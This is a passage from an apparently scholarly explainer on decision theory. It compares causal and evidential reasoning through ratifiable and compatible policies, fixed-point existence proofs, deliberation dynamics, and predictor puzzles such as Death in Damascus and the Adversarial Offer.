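Always choosing a is compatible and earns 2. Always choosing b earns 1 and is also compatible, because an agent that expects its opponent to choose b does best by choosing b. Choosing a with probability p = 1/3 is compatible too, because the two actions are then equally good. This mixture earns 2/3, the lowest value of any policy in the game.

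Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem whose best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. Let p be the probability of the action a₁. The payoffs are

- for a₁: 1 − 100(p − 1/2)²;
- for a₂: −100(p − 1/2)².

Both actions carry the same penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from an even mixture, and a₁ also carries a bonus of 1. The ex ante value is p − 100(p − 1/2)², which is highest at p = 101/200. Under that policy, a₁ yields 0.9975 and a₂ yields −0.0025, so the actions the agent takes are not equally good. Since a₁ is better by 1 at every p, the only compatible policy is to always take a₁. That policy earns the bonus of 1 but incurs a penalty of 25.

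| Problem | Compatible policies | Their V | Optimal policy | Its V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Always two-box | 5 | Always one-box | 10 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay with probability 1/2 | 5 | The same | 5 |
| Death in Damascus, with a chance of escape in Aleppo | Flee with probability 2/3 | 6.67 | The same | 6.67 |
| Coordination game | Choose a with probability 1, 0 or 1/3 | 2, 1 or 0.67 | Always a | 2 |
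| Bell and colleagues' problem | Always a₁ | −24 | a₁ with probability 101/200 | 0.5025 |

The optimal policy is compatible in three of these problems because the predictor or opponent draws its action from π and the agent's payoff stays the same if the two swap actions. For example, being in Aleppo while Death is in Damascus is worth 10, and so is the reverse. A small shift in policy therefore changes V equally through the agent's own action and through the environment's response, so V changes at the rate 2[q(a;π) − V(π)] as the policy shifts towards a. At an optimal policy no shift raises V, so no action is worth more than V(π), and the policy is compatible. Newcomb's payoffs lack this symmetry, since two-boxing is worth 15 when the predictor expects one-boxing, while one-boxing is worth 0 when it expects two-boxing.

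### When a compatible policy exists

Bell and colleagues prove that a compatible policy exists whenever the environment's response varies continuously with the agent's policy. To prove this for two actions, let g(p) be the value of a₁ minus the value of a₂ when the agent takes a₁ with probability p. Always taking a₁ is compatible if g(1) is at least 0, and always taking a₂ is compatible if g(0) is at most 0. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by continuity it equals zero somewhere in between, and the mixture at that point is compatible.

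With more actions, the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. For each policy π, let B(π) be the set of policies that use only actions that are best when the environment responds to π. A policy π is compatible exactly when it belongs to B(π). The theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if three conditions hold.

1. The set of all policies must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A policy is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and the set of such lists has all four properties. Convexity means that any mixture of two policies is also a policy.
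2. Each B(π) must be non-empty and convex. Among finitely many actions at least one is best, and a mixture of policies that use only best actions also uses only best actions.
3. Membership must survive limits. Suppose the policies πₙ approach π, the policies λₙ approach λ, and each λₙ belongs to B(πₙ). Then λ must belong to B(π). Any action that λ uses is one that λₙ also uses once n is large enough, so it is a best action against πₙ. Because the action values are continuous, it's still a best action against π.

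For problems with many states, Bell and colleagues hold the environment's response to π fixed. This leaves an ordinary Markov decision process, and its optimal policies replace B(π).

Only the third condition uses continuity, but the proof fails without it. Suppose that a₁ pays 1 and a₂ pays 0 unless the agent is certain to take a₁, in which case the payoffs swap. Let p be the probability that the agent takes a₁. If p is below 1, a₁ is better, so no policy that sometimes takes a₂ is compatible. Always taking a₁ isn't compatible either, because a₂ is better when p = 1. The problem also has no optimal policy, since V equals p for every p below 1 and drops to 0 at p = 1.

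The example requires a predictor that can tell a probability of 0.999999 from certainty. The response becomes continuous if the predictor instead runs the agent's program n times and swaps the payoffs only if every run produces a₁. The payoffs then swap with probability pⁿ, so a₁ is worth 1 − pⁿ and a₂ is worth pⁿ. Continuity restores a compatible policy, and the only one has pⁿ = 1/2. With 100 runs, this policy has p of about 0.993 and V of 0.5, while the optimal policy takes a₁ with probability of about 0.955 and earns about 0.95. As n grows, the optimal value approaches 1, but the compatible policy still earns only 0.5.

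*A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) uses Kakutani's theorem to prove a similar result for agents that can set a randomising device. Halpern assumes that randomising does not itself reduce the agent's utility, and that the probability of each state given a randomised act is the weighted average of its probabilities given the deterministic acts. Death in Damascus meets the averaging assumption because Death's probabilities match the man's. The predictor that samples 100 runs does not meet it, so the averaging assumption is sufficient for a compatible policy but not necessary.

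### Compatible policies and Nash equilibrium

Kakutani's theorem is also a standard way to prove that games have Nash equilibria, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies. In a two-player symmetric game, both players have the same actions and receive the same payoff for playing a given action against another. If the opponent follows the agent's own policy π, then q(a;π) is the agent's expected payoff from playing a against π. The policy is compatible if every action it uses is a best response to π. By symmetry the same is true of the opponent, so, as Bell and colleagues point out, π is compatible exactly when (π,π) is a Nash equilibrium.

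Testing for an equilibrium means changing one player's strategy while the other's stays fixed, which corresponds to an intervention on the draw. V(π) measures what happens when both players change together. The two favor opposite policies in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with probability p gets 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so always defecting is the only compatible policy, and it earns 1. But V is 1 + p, so always cooperating is best and earns 2.

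In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the two standards agree more closely. Suppose the opponent sees the agent's policy and plays a best response to it. Bell and colleagues note that only a maximin policy, which makes the agent's worst-case payoff as high as possible, can then be compatible. The opponent's best response always gives the agent its worst-case payoff, so a maximin policy also has the highest V. In rock-paper-scissors, the maximin policy plays each move with probability 1/3.

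Skyrms explains how equilibria can also arise from what players know about themselves. Suppose an agent knows that it will receive some piece of information and then take the action with the highest causal expected utility. It also knows which action it would take after each piece. Several pieces may lead it to the same action A. Since A is best after each of them, A is best on average across them. If the agent learns that it will do A, it learns only that one of those pieces arrived, so A is best given that the agent does it. The agent can therefore be sure that whatever it does will be ratifiable.

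In 1987 the game theorist Robert Aumann made a similar argument, without the philosophers' vocabulary, about players who all know that they will maximise expected utility. Such players are in a correlated equilibrium, which means that their actions may be correlated through private signals, but no player gains by departing from the action its own signal leads it to take. Skyrms adds that if the players share the same probabilities and already know what they will do, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

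### From ratifiability to deliberation

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who developed the standard form of evidential decision theory (EDT), introduced ratifiability in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Halpern quotes his advice to pick whatever suits "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Jeffrey wanted EDT to recommend taking both boxes without relying on causal notions, so he distinguished a decision from the act that carries it out. Someone who has decided to take one box has strong evidence that the million is there. Given that evidence, reaching for both boxes at the last moment would pay $1,000 more, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable, whereas the decision to take both is.

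Skyrms gave the idea an exact form. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility of act B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it does A. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as large as U(B | A) for every B. EDT compares U(A | A) with U(B | B), which evaluates each act with its own probabilities, while ratifiability evaluates both acts with the probabilities that go with A. For a deterministic policy, EDT compares the V of two policies, and ratifiability compares q for two actions under a single policy.

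Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability does not make EDT and CDT agree in every case. Skyrms showed why with the case of the Nice Demon, who rewards the agent for being predictable. Act 1 pays 1 if the demon predicted it, act 2 pays 2 if the demon predicted it, and a wrong prediction pays nothing. The agent is certain that the prediction is right, and both acts are ratifiable. EDT values them at 1 and 2 right up to the choice. But once the agent has settled on act 1, CDT values act 1 at 1 and act 2 at 0. Skyrms used this case to prove that no coherent deliberative process in which the agent's conditional probabilities change continuously can always make the two theories agree.

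In the 1980s Skyrms and Ellery Eells began to model deliberation. In their models, an agent starts with probabilities for its own acts, works out each act's expected utility, and then revises the probabilities, usually towards the better acts. The new probabilities change the expected utilities, so the agent repeats the calculation. If the probabilities stop changing, they describe a mixed strategy.

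A simple rule shows how this works in Death in Damascus. At each step, the man raises d by 0.02 times the amount by which staying is better than fleeing, or lowers it correspondingly if fleeing is better. If he starts at 0.9, d falls to 0.74, then 0.64, then 0.59, and approaches 1/2. In Newcomb's problem, the same rule leads an agent to two-boxing from any starting point. But if the man multiplies by 0.1 instead of 0.02, his steps are too large to converge, and d alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Skyrms likewise warns that deliberation may fail to converge even when a ratifiable act exists.

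Simon Huttegger later used these models to argue that, under certain assumptions, an evidential agent who deliberates this way comes to agree with a causal one in Newcomb's problem. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) objects that these assumptions are questionable and that Death in Damascus requires even more questionable ones.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, a rule he calls Piaf's maxim after Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". In one of his cases, Mary faces Newcomb's problem with prizes of $10 and $1 and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. She types in her choice, then sees what is in the boxes before the choice is carried out. Under EDT, she values one-boxing at $9 and two-boxing at $2 before she looks. After she looks, she values two-boxing more highly whatever she has seen,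 provided that she is unsure what she typed. She can predict this change of mind. A causal agent prefers two-boxing both before and after looking, so it does not change its mind.

CDT agents can still foresee regret in Death in Damascus. Arntzenius considers this a problem and replaces standard CDT with a "deliberational" theory, in which deliberation may end in a mixed decision instead of a single act. James Joyce reached a similar view in 2012. An agent may regret the particular act that results from a mixed decision, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the act's rationality but Joyce does not.

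Whether the man regrets his choice depends on what Death predicts. If Death responds only to π and makes an independent draw, a man whose coin lands on staying learns nothing new about where Death is, so both cities are still worth 5. If Death has predicted the act itself, a man who finds himself staying has evidence that Death is in Damascus and will wish he had gone to Aleppo. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius's proposal calculates expected utilities incorrectly in many such cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

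### Is ratifiability a requirement of rationality?

According to Wolfgang Schwarz, adding a ratifiability constraint to CDT was a popular response to unstable problems in the early 1980s. William Harper, who had introduced Death in Damascus with Gibbard, went furthest, holding that only ratifiable options are rational and that CDT makes no recommendation when there are none. He called such cases "genuinely pathological". Halpern disagrees, because randomising takes mental effort and a problem that counts that effort against the agent can easily lack a ratifiable option.

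One argument for a ratifiability constraint comes from cases like one that Andy Egan published in 2007. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot, and knows that people who pull the trigger tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If he initially thinks he probably lacks the lesion, he should shoot according to CDT. Egan thought this was wrong because shooting would be evidence that the assassin would miss. The constraint rules out shooting, but it may also rule out refraining. If the assassin learns that he will refrain, he has less reason to fear the lesion and more reason to shoot. The constraint then rules out both acts unless he can randomise.

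Skyrms proved that if an act remains ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the agent's conditional probabilities change continuously, then the act has the highest causal expected utility when the agent chooses it. Pursuing a ratifiable act is therefore safe by CDT's own standard, but the result does not show that an agent must pursue one. When an agent can see that no act is ratifiable, Skyrms thinks it may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility, whatever regrets it anticipates. Halpern sides with Joyce and goes further, holding that the agent should do what CDT recommends and that this is the right choice even if the agent regrets it afterwards.

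In policy-dependent problems, part of this dispute is about self-knowledge. If an agent knows its policy π and takes only actions that maximise q(·;π), its policy is compatible by definition, and no further constraint is necessary. The man who believes that he will stay nine times in ten and therefore flees has correctly applied CDT to a false belief. Whether he is irrational depends on whether a rational agent must know its own policy. Skyrms warns that such knowledge is a strong assumption. In Newcomb's problem, it requires a CDT agent to be certain from the start that it will take both boxes. In the Mean Demon problem, an agent can know that it will maximise expected utility only if it assigns probabilities of exactly 2/3 and 1/3 to its two acts.

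Isaac Levi went further and denied that a deliberating agent should assign any probabilities to its own acts. If he is right, the agent has no believed policy to use as π in q(a;π). Joyce replied that CDT does not generally need such probabilities, but agents may legitimately have them. In Death in Damascus, however, a causal agent needs them to compare the two cities.

Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object to ending deliberation with a probability distribution over options, because they think deliberation should settle on an option. This objection has less force when the agent can choose a policy by setting a randomising device, since the setting is then itself an option. It has more force when the agent's probabilities describe only how undecided it is, because the agent still has to act, and having been evenly divided beforehand does not make an unratifiable act ratifiable.

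### Choosing among several compatible policies

In the coordination game, compatibility alone does not rank the policy worth 2 above the policy worth 2/3. Schwarz describes a rule by which the agent chooses, from the ratifiable options, one with the highest expected utility given its current beliefs. If the agent currently thinks that its opponent will choose a with probability 0.2, then a is worth 0.4 and b is worth 0.8, so the agent chooses b. Another rule ranks compatible policies by their ex ante value, which leads the agent to adopt the policy of always choosing a.

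Another test is whether a policy is stable. Under the deliberation rule described above, an agent that starts with p above 1/3 moves towards always choosing a, and one that starts below 1/3 moves towards always choosing b. Only an agent that starts at exactly 1/3 stays there, so the worst policy is unstable. But both of the other policies are stable, and an agent that starts below 1/3 will still end up with 1 instead of 2. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers both causal expected utility and stability as ways of choosing among the equilibria of a Newcomb variant.

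The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow and others have proposed treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. With two options, A and B, the degree for A is U(A | A) − U(B | A), and the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. In the coordination game the degrees are 2 for a and 1 for b, so the agent chooses a. The rule also gives an answer when the agent cannot randomise and neither option is ratifiable. In the version of Death in Damascus with a chance of escape, the degree is 5 − 10 = −5 for Aleppo and 0 − 10 = −10 for Damascus, so the man should flee. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take, even though, given that the agent takes it, it has better prospects than every alternative.

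Ranking compatible policies by V raises a different problem for a causal theorist, because the ranking gives weight to the environment's response to the policy, which a two-boxer ignores in Newcomb's problem. A defender can say that V only breaks ties among policies that CDT already permits, so it never overrules a causal comparison. But an agent that is certain it will choose b expects 1 from choosing b and 0 from choosing a, so it would have no causal reason to switch to a. V could therefore guide the agent only before it formed that belief.

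## Predictors that foresee or punish randomising

A fair coin saves the man in Damascus half the time because Death knows how likely he is to stay but not how the coin will land. If Death could also foresee how it lands, tossing it would not help him. Critics of CDT have used predictors with this ability, and predictors that penalise randomising, to construct problems in which a causal agent willingly gives money to a stranger.

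### Four things a predictor may respond to

Descriptions of these problems often say only that the predictor is accurate. It could be responding to

- the action the agent will actually take, including the result of any coin it tosses;
- the exact probabilities in the agent's policy π, but not the draw;
- a few sampled actions, which it might get by running the agent's program several times;
- the mere fact that the agent randomises, whatever probabilities it uses.

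If Death foresees the action itself without error, he is in Damascus whenever the man stays and in Aleppo whenever the man flees, so V is 0 for every policy. If Death knows only the probabilities and draws independently from them, V is 20d(1 − d), as before. V is then 5 for a fair coin, because Death cannot foresee how it will land.

The causal action values are the same in both cases, because intervening on the man's action leaves Death where he is. A fair coin is therefore still the only policy compatible with CDT, but if Death can foresee how the coin lands, the man dies every time he uses it. The formula V = Σ π(a) q(a;π) fails here because it assumes that, given π, the agent's draw is independent of the predictor's response, when in fact the two always match.

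A predictor can foresee a coin flip by ordinary means. Most programs compute their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can compute the same numbers. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) consider a coin like this, which looks random to the man but is predictable to Death. The man values his life at $1,000, and fleeing costs $1. By the causal calculation, the two cities are equally good when he stays with probability 0.5005. If he uses the coin, he dies wherever he goes, and nearly half the time he has also paid $1 to flee. Levinstein and Soares think he should stay and keep the dollar.

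A predictor that samples is less dangerous. Suppose Death runs the man's program three times and goes to the city that comes up more often. If the man stays in Damascus with probability 0.9, Death goes there with probability 0.972, and V is about 1.2, compared with 1.8 when Death takes one sample and 1 when Death always goes to the likelier city. The man still earns 5 if he tosses a fair coin, because the sampled tosses don't help Death predict the next one.

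### Nozick's rule for randomisers

Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for any agent it expects to randomise, whatever the probabilities. If the opaque box holds 10 when filled and the other box always holds 5, an agent that always takes only the opaque box earns 10. An agent that does so with probability p below 1 finds the opaque box empty and gets the 5 only when it takes both boxes, so its expected payoff is 5(1 − p). At p = 0.99 this is 0.05, compared with 9.95 if the predictor instead filled the box with probability p.

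Under Nozick's rule, every mixture earns less than either deterministic policy, so an agent can't gain by randomising. If the being instead filled the box whenever one-boxing was the more likely action, V would be 15 − 5p for every p above 1/2. An agent with p = 0.51 would then earn 12.45, more than the 10 a committed one-boxer gets. Nozick's rule doesn't change what CDT recommends, since two-boxing is better by 5 at every p.

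In other problems, a penalty for mixing leaves a causal agent with no stable choice. Schwarz imagines that Death predicts the man's act correctly only 60% of the time, but that Death's sister will kill him at once if he ends up undecided. Settling on a city gives him a 40% chance of survival, worth 4, while indecision is worth 0. Yet once he has settled on Damascus, he would have a 60% chance of surviving in Aleppo, and vice versa. So neither city is ratifiable, though Schwarz suggests that the man should choose one anyway.

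### Paying for an unpredictable coin

In Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014), Death foresees whatever the man decides for himself, including whether to toss a coin, but cannot foresee how a certain merchant's coin will land. The merchant charges a small fee, Δ, to pick the man's city by tossing that coin.

With survival worth 10, the man can expect 5 − Δ if he buys the coin toss and almost nothing if he doesn't, so EDT recommends buying it. For the causal calculation, let e be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Going to Aleppo is worth 10e and staying is worth 10(1 − e). These add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more. The coin toss is worth 5 − Δ whatever e is, so CDT never recommends it. If a life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1, the toss is worth $499 and at least one of the cities is worth $500 or more. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal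 decision theorists would refuse the coin.

Lu replies in *On Dicing with Death* that the man should not pay for something he can do for free. He can toss the penny instead of giving it to the merchant, or he can let his own indecision work as a chance device, as William Harper proposed in 1986. Harper assumed that Death can foresee which mixture the man adopts but not its outcome. On that assumption, a free toss earns 5 and the merchant's toss earns 5 − Δ, so the man is right to follow CDT and refuse the merchant.

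Ahmed's case therefore works only if Death can foresee how the man's indecision resolves. Lu finds this hard to make sense of. Statistics about the man's past would not cover such an unusual day, and a simulation of his deliberation would take Death only as far as the point where both cities look equally good. But a simulation could also include whatever breaks the tie. If the man were a program that settled ties with a seeded random number generator, his choice would look random to him, but Death could still compute it from the seed.

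Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles, the gadget takes away his information and is clearly worth the scar. Lu thinks the gadget is useless if the goalkeeper instead makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. He thinks people who favour Ahmed's coin are imagining the goalkeeper who watches. But if the goalkeeper with closed eyes still saves 99% of ordinary kicks and only half of the randomised ones, kickers who use the gadget will score far more often, so someone who already favours the coin will think the kicker should use it.

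Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* separates the cases by what Death can foresee. The table gives the average payoffs if a causal agent stays undecided until something breaks the tie.

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − Δ |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − Δ |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in two rows and worse only in Ahmed's. In this comparison, only the causal agent can randomise for free, through its indecision, although the evidential agent would also prefer free randomisation to paying the merchant.

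Schwarz then questions whether CDT recommends indecision in Ahmed's row. In Skyrms's models of deliberation, an agent compares each option with its present state of indecision. If Death can foresee the tie-break, being undecided means certain death and is worth 0, although each city on its own is worth 5. The agent would rather do anything else, so indecision is not an equilibrium. Buying the toss isn't one either, because an agent that is sure it will buy the toss does slightly better by going straight to Aleppo. Schwarz concludes that CDT permits none of the options here. One could say that decision theory gives no answer, or add a rule that ranks the unstable states by expected utility, which puts buying the toss first.

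### The Adversarial Offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a causal agent that pays to enter a losing bet, whereas Ahmed's passes up a benefit. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she predicted he would not take. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no way of randomising that she cannot foresee.

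The boxes are already full or empty, so a causal buyer values them according to his beliefs about yesterday's prediction. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the predictor predicted he would take box 1, box 2 or neither, respectively.

1. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted that he would take it, so its probability of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the probability is p₀ + p₁.
2. The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, this equals 1 + p₀, which is at least 1.
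3. At least one of the boxes therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more of being full.
4. That box has expected contents of at least $1.50 and costs $1, so buying it looks like a gain of at least $0.50.

A buyer who follows CDT will buy a box. Whichever box he buys, the seller foresaw the purchase with probability 0.75, so the box is full with probability only 0.25. Its contents are worth $0.75 on average, which gives him an average loss of $0.25. He will agree with this valuation as soon as he has paid, because his purchase is evidence of what she predicted. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory takes that evidence into account beforehand and refuses both boxes.

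Two-boxers in Newcomb's problem can say that they made the best of a bad situation, since the million was never there for them to take. This is harder for a buyer in the Adversarial Offer to say, because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that someone who expects never to meet Newcomb's being can ignore what two-boxing would cost, but the Adversarial Offer gives other people a reason to seek out causal agents and make it to them.

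### A seller who takes one sample

The seller needs to foresee which box the buyer will take, even if he decides by tossing a coin. To see how much this matters, suppose instead that the seller can only run the buyer's program once, with random numbers independent of the buyer's, and puts $3 in each box that this run does not take.

Let π(i) be the probability that the buyer takes box i. The box is full with probability 1 − π(i), so buying it is worth

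3(1 − π(i)) − 1 = 2 − 3π(i),

and refusing is worth 0. A compatible policy cannot include refusing. Refusing is a best action only if neither box is worth more than 0, and this requires both π(1) and π(2) to be at least 2/3, which is impossible. The buyer must therefore always buy. If he always bought the same box, the other would be worth $2 and his own would be worth −$1, so he must use both boxes, and they must be equally good. The sole compatible policy is to buy each box half the time. Each is then worth $0.50, and so is the policy.

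The ex ante value is

V = π(1)(2 − 3π(1)) + π(2)(2 − 3π(2)).

Each term is highest when the probability is 1/3, so the best policy is to buy each box a third of the time and refuse otherwise. This policy earns about $0.67 on average. Refusing earns nothing, but a higher probability of refusing makes the seller's sample more likely to refuse, in which case she fills both boxes. Under this policy, buying either box gains $1 on average and refusing gains nothing, so at the moment of choice the buyer has a causal reason to buy.

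The CDT buyer earns about $0.17 less than the best policy, but he still makes money from the seller, whereas a buyer who always refuses makes nothing. Because a full box holds $3, the seller profits only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the original offer, the CDT buyer loses because her accuracy of 0.75 applies to the purchase itself. Against a fair coin, a single independent sample is right only half the time.

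### Can the agent always randomise?

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller need only predict slightly better than chance, which answers a defender of CDT who could object that no real agent need be so predictable. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she can fill boxes with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. The buyer will value some box at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys will contain about $0.95 on average. People are somewhat predictable even when they try not to be. By October 2020, an online program for rock-paper-scissors had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

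One could argue that such people aren't following CDT, because a true causal agent would outguess the seller or randomise. That would mean no deterministic program whose source code the seller has read could follow CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory, and the theory would then not apply to many artificial agents.

A buyer with an unpredictable coin may still be predictable, because a causal agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two boxes. It is willing to toss only when the boxes look equally good, and even then CDT allows it to break the tie in some other way, such as by always taking box 1. A seller who knows the tie-breaking rule can foresee the purchase. The seller could also put an extra cent in box 1 permanently, so that a buyer who thought the boxes otherwise equal would strictly prefer box 1.

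The seller can also respond to the buyer's decision to randomise. Even if she cannot foresee how a coin will land, she may be able to predict his decision to toss it as reliably as any other decision. Suppose she follows a rule like Nozick's and fills neither box if she predicts that the buyer will randomise. Anyone who randomises between the boxes then loses his dollar. However, a buyer who suspects that she has predicted this will think both boxes are probably empty, and CDT will recommend that he keep his money.

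Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore let the seller watch the buyer. She fills the boxes according to her prediction, but empties them if she sees him toss a coin or detects from his brain activity that he is using a counting rhyme such as "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Buying at random now causes the boxes to be empty and loses about $1, so a causal buyer will not do it. He is left with the original options, and by the original argument he buys a box, losing $0.25 on average. The seller does not have to predict the coin toss, because the penalty stops the buyer from using a coin.

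They also describe a version in which she does not watch him but puts more money in the boxes the more he suspects that both are empty. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that both are empty, his probabilities that each box is full add up to at least 50%, so he must think one of them is at least 25% likely to be full. That box would look worth buying if a full box held more than $4.

A defender of CDT may object that these sellers are too contrived to matter, or that the theory was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causal decision theorists use to show the merits of their theory, and that people would still want a theory for predictable agents.

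### Requiring a ratifiable choice

If the buyer cannot randomise, none of his three options is ratifiable. If he knows that he will buy box 1, box 2 is probably full, and vice versa. If he knows that he will refuse, both are probably full. Cooper and colleagues allow their agents to randomise partly because the ratificationist version of CDT otherwise works badly even in simple problems. If the buyer can toss a coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict, the only ratifiable policy is to buy each box half the time, which makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty for anyone who randomises, a buyer who knows that he will randomise should refuse, and no policy is ratifiable. The seller's response changes abruptly as soon as the policy becomes mixed, so the proof that a ratifiable policy exists when responses are continuous does not apply.

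In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses the beliefs he had before deliberating. On the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, an option must maximise expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent has taken account of where its deliberation is leading. The buyer then cannot settle on either box or on refusing, and should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how his indecision will resolve, the buyer makes a profit and does better than an evidential buyer. If she can foresee it, there is no equilibrium. Schwarz still thinks that refusing is intuitively better than buying, and sees no appeal in the idea that buying is right.

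James Joyce's account relies on the step-by-step deliberation that Skyrms and Eells modelled. As Levinstein and Soares present it, an agent that finds one option better gains evidence that it will take that option, because it regards itself as someone who takes the better option. When deliberation settles in Death in Damascus, Joyce permits the man to pick either city.

This permission is a weakness when the predictor can foresee the pick. A buyer who deliberates in Joyce's way may end up evenly divided between the boxes and then pick one. If the seller predicts that pick correctly 75% of the time, the buyer loses $0.25 on average. Schwarz avoids this result by denying that foreseeable indecision is an equilibrium, but he then has to explain why refusing to buy is better when CDT does not recommend it. The preference for refusing seems to come from comparing the payoffs of different policies,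 which is not how CDT compares actions.

Levinstein and Soares also give an example, Death on Olympus, in which even the best option by that comparison can never be ratifiable. The man can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to him. If he dies on Olympus, he talks to the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
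|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing the mountain is worse than going to either city wherever Death is, so every version of CDT that respects dominance rules it out. But if Death always foresees where the man will be, the man gets $0 in either city and $500 on the mountain. Climbing is better than tossing a fair coin between the cities only if Death foresees how the coin lands. If Death instead makes an independent draw from the man's policy, the coin toss also earns $500 on average.

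### Refusing the offer in advance

Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the offer so that the buyer loses money for certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer chooses between the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She does not try to predict whether he will accept this offer, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

On Monday, a causal buyer treats his own future choice like any other uncertain event. He knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. This is a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers made at different times that an agent accepts even though together they guarantee a loss. Only Tuesday's choice has to follow CDT, since an evidential agent that knew it would be a causal agent on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

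One repair has the agent do on Tuesday what it would have committed to on Monday. A plan to refuse both offers is better than paying $0.20, so the agent turns down the Monday offer and avoids the certain loss. But the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday, and a causal comparison of plans at that point still favors buying one of them. The agent also still loses an average of $0.25 in the original one-day offer. Barnett's policy-based CDT does better if the seller's prediction depends on the buyer's decision procedure, because it evaluates the policy from before the prediction. The value of a policy of buying is then −$0.25, and that of refusing is 0.

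Dating the commitment from the first decision in a problem has strange consequences. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent follows the plan it would have chosen on Thursday, it will take one box. Without the peppermint decision, it would have no decision to make before the scan and would take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also ask what should happen if the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision. She shares the buyer's beliefs, decision theory and bank account, but the buyer makes Tuesday's choice.

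### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

A causal decision theorist can accept the loss and deny that it shows anything wrong with the choices. Agents often have good reasons to evaluate a choice differently at different times. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines it, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to one-boxing, but afterwards it takes both boxes. Similarly, in the transparent version, an evidential agent would pay to commit itself before it sees the money but not after.

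Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those cases, between the two evaluations, the causal agent loses its influence over the box and the evidential agent sees what is inside. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. They also point out that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch book arguments, and that it would be odd to accept those and reject this one. They concede that it is unclear in general what one can infer from sequences of choices, but the one-day offer does not involve a sequence.

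Another objection is that the seller knows more than the buyer, whereas a bookmaker in a proper Dutch book knows no more than the customer. This is easily fixed by having an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside.

Schwarz is not troubled by the Monday payment, because a person who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday may reasonably pay to prevent it. A problem that J. Dmitri Gallow published in 2021 worries Schwarz more. Three boxes, A, B and C, form a cycle. A predictor puts nothing in the box she expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one after that. The agent takes a box and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one.

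An agent that expects to keep its box thinks it is empty and the next one holds $100. An agent that expects to swap thinks its current box holds the debt and the next one is empty. Swapping is worth $100 either way and costs $60, so CDT recommends it whichever box the agent took first. If the predictor is always right, the agent pays $60 and ends up with an empty box. An evidential agent keeps its first box, which is also empty, and pays nothing.

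Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor puts a debt in the first box of agents who will swap and nothing in the first box of agents who won't. But he still finds it odd that the agent would pay $60 to swap when every box looked equally good at the start. Here too the predictor must be able to foresee an arbitrary choice. If the agent picks its first box at random and the predictor cannot foresee which, the agent's expected value for every box is zero, and swapping wastes $60.

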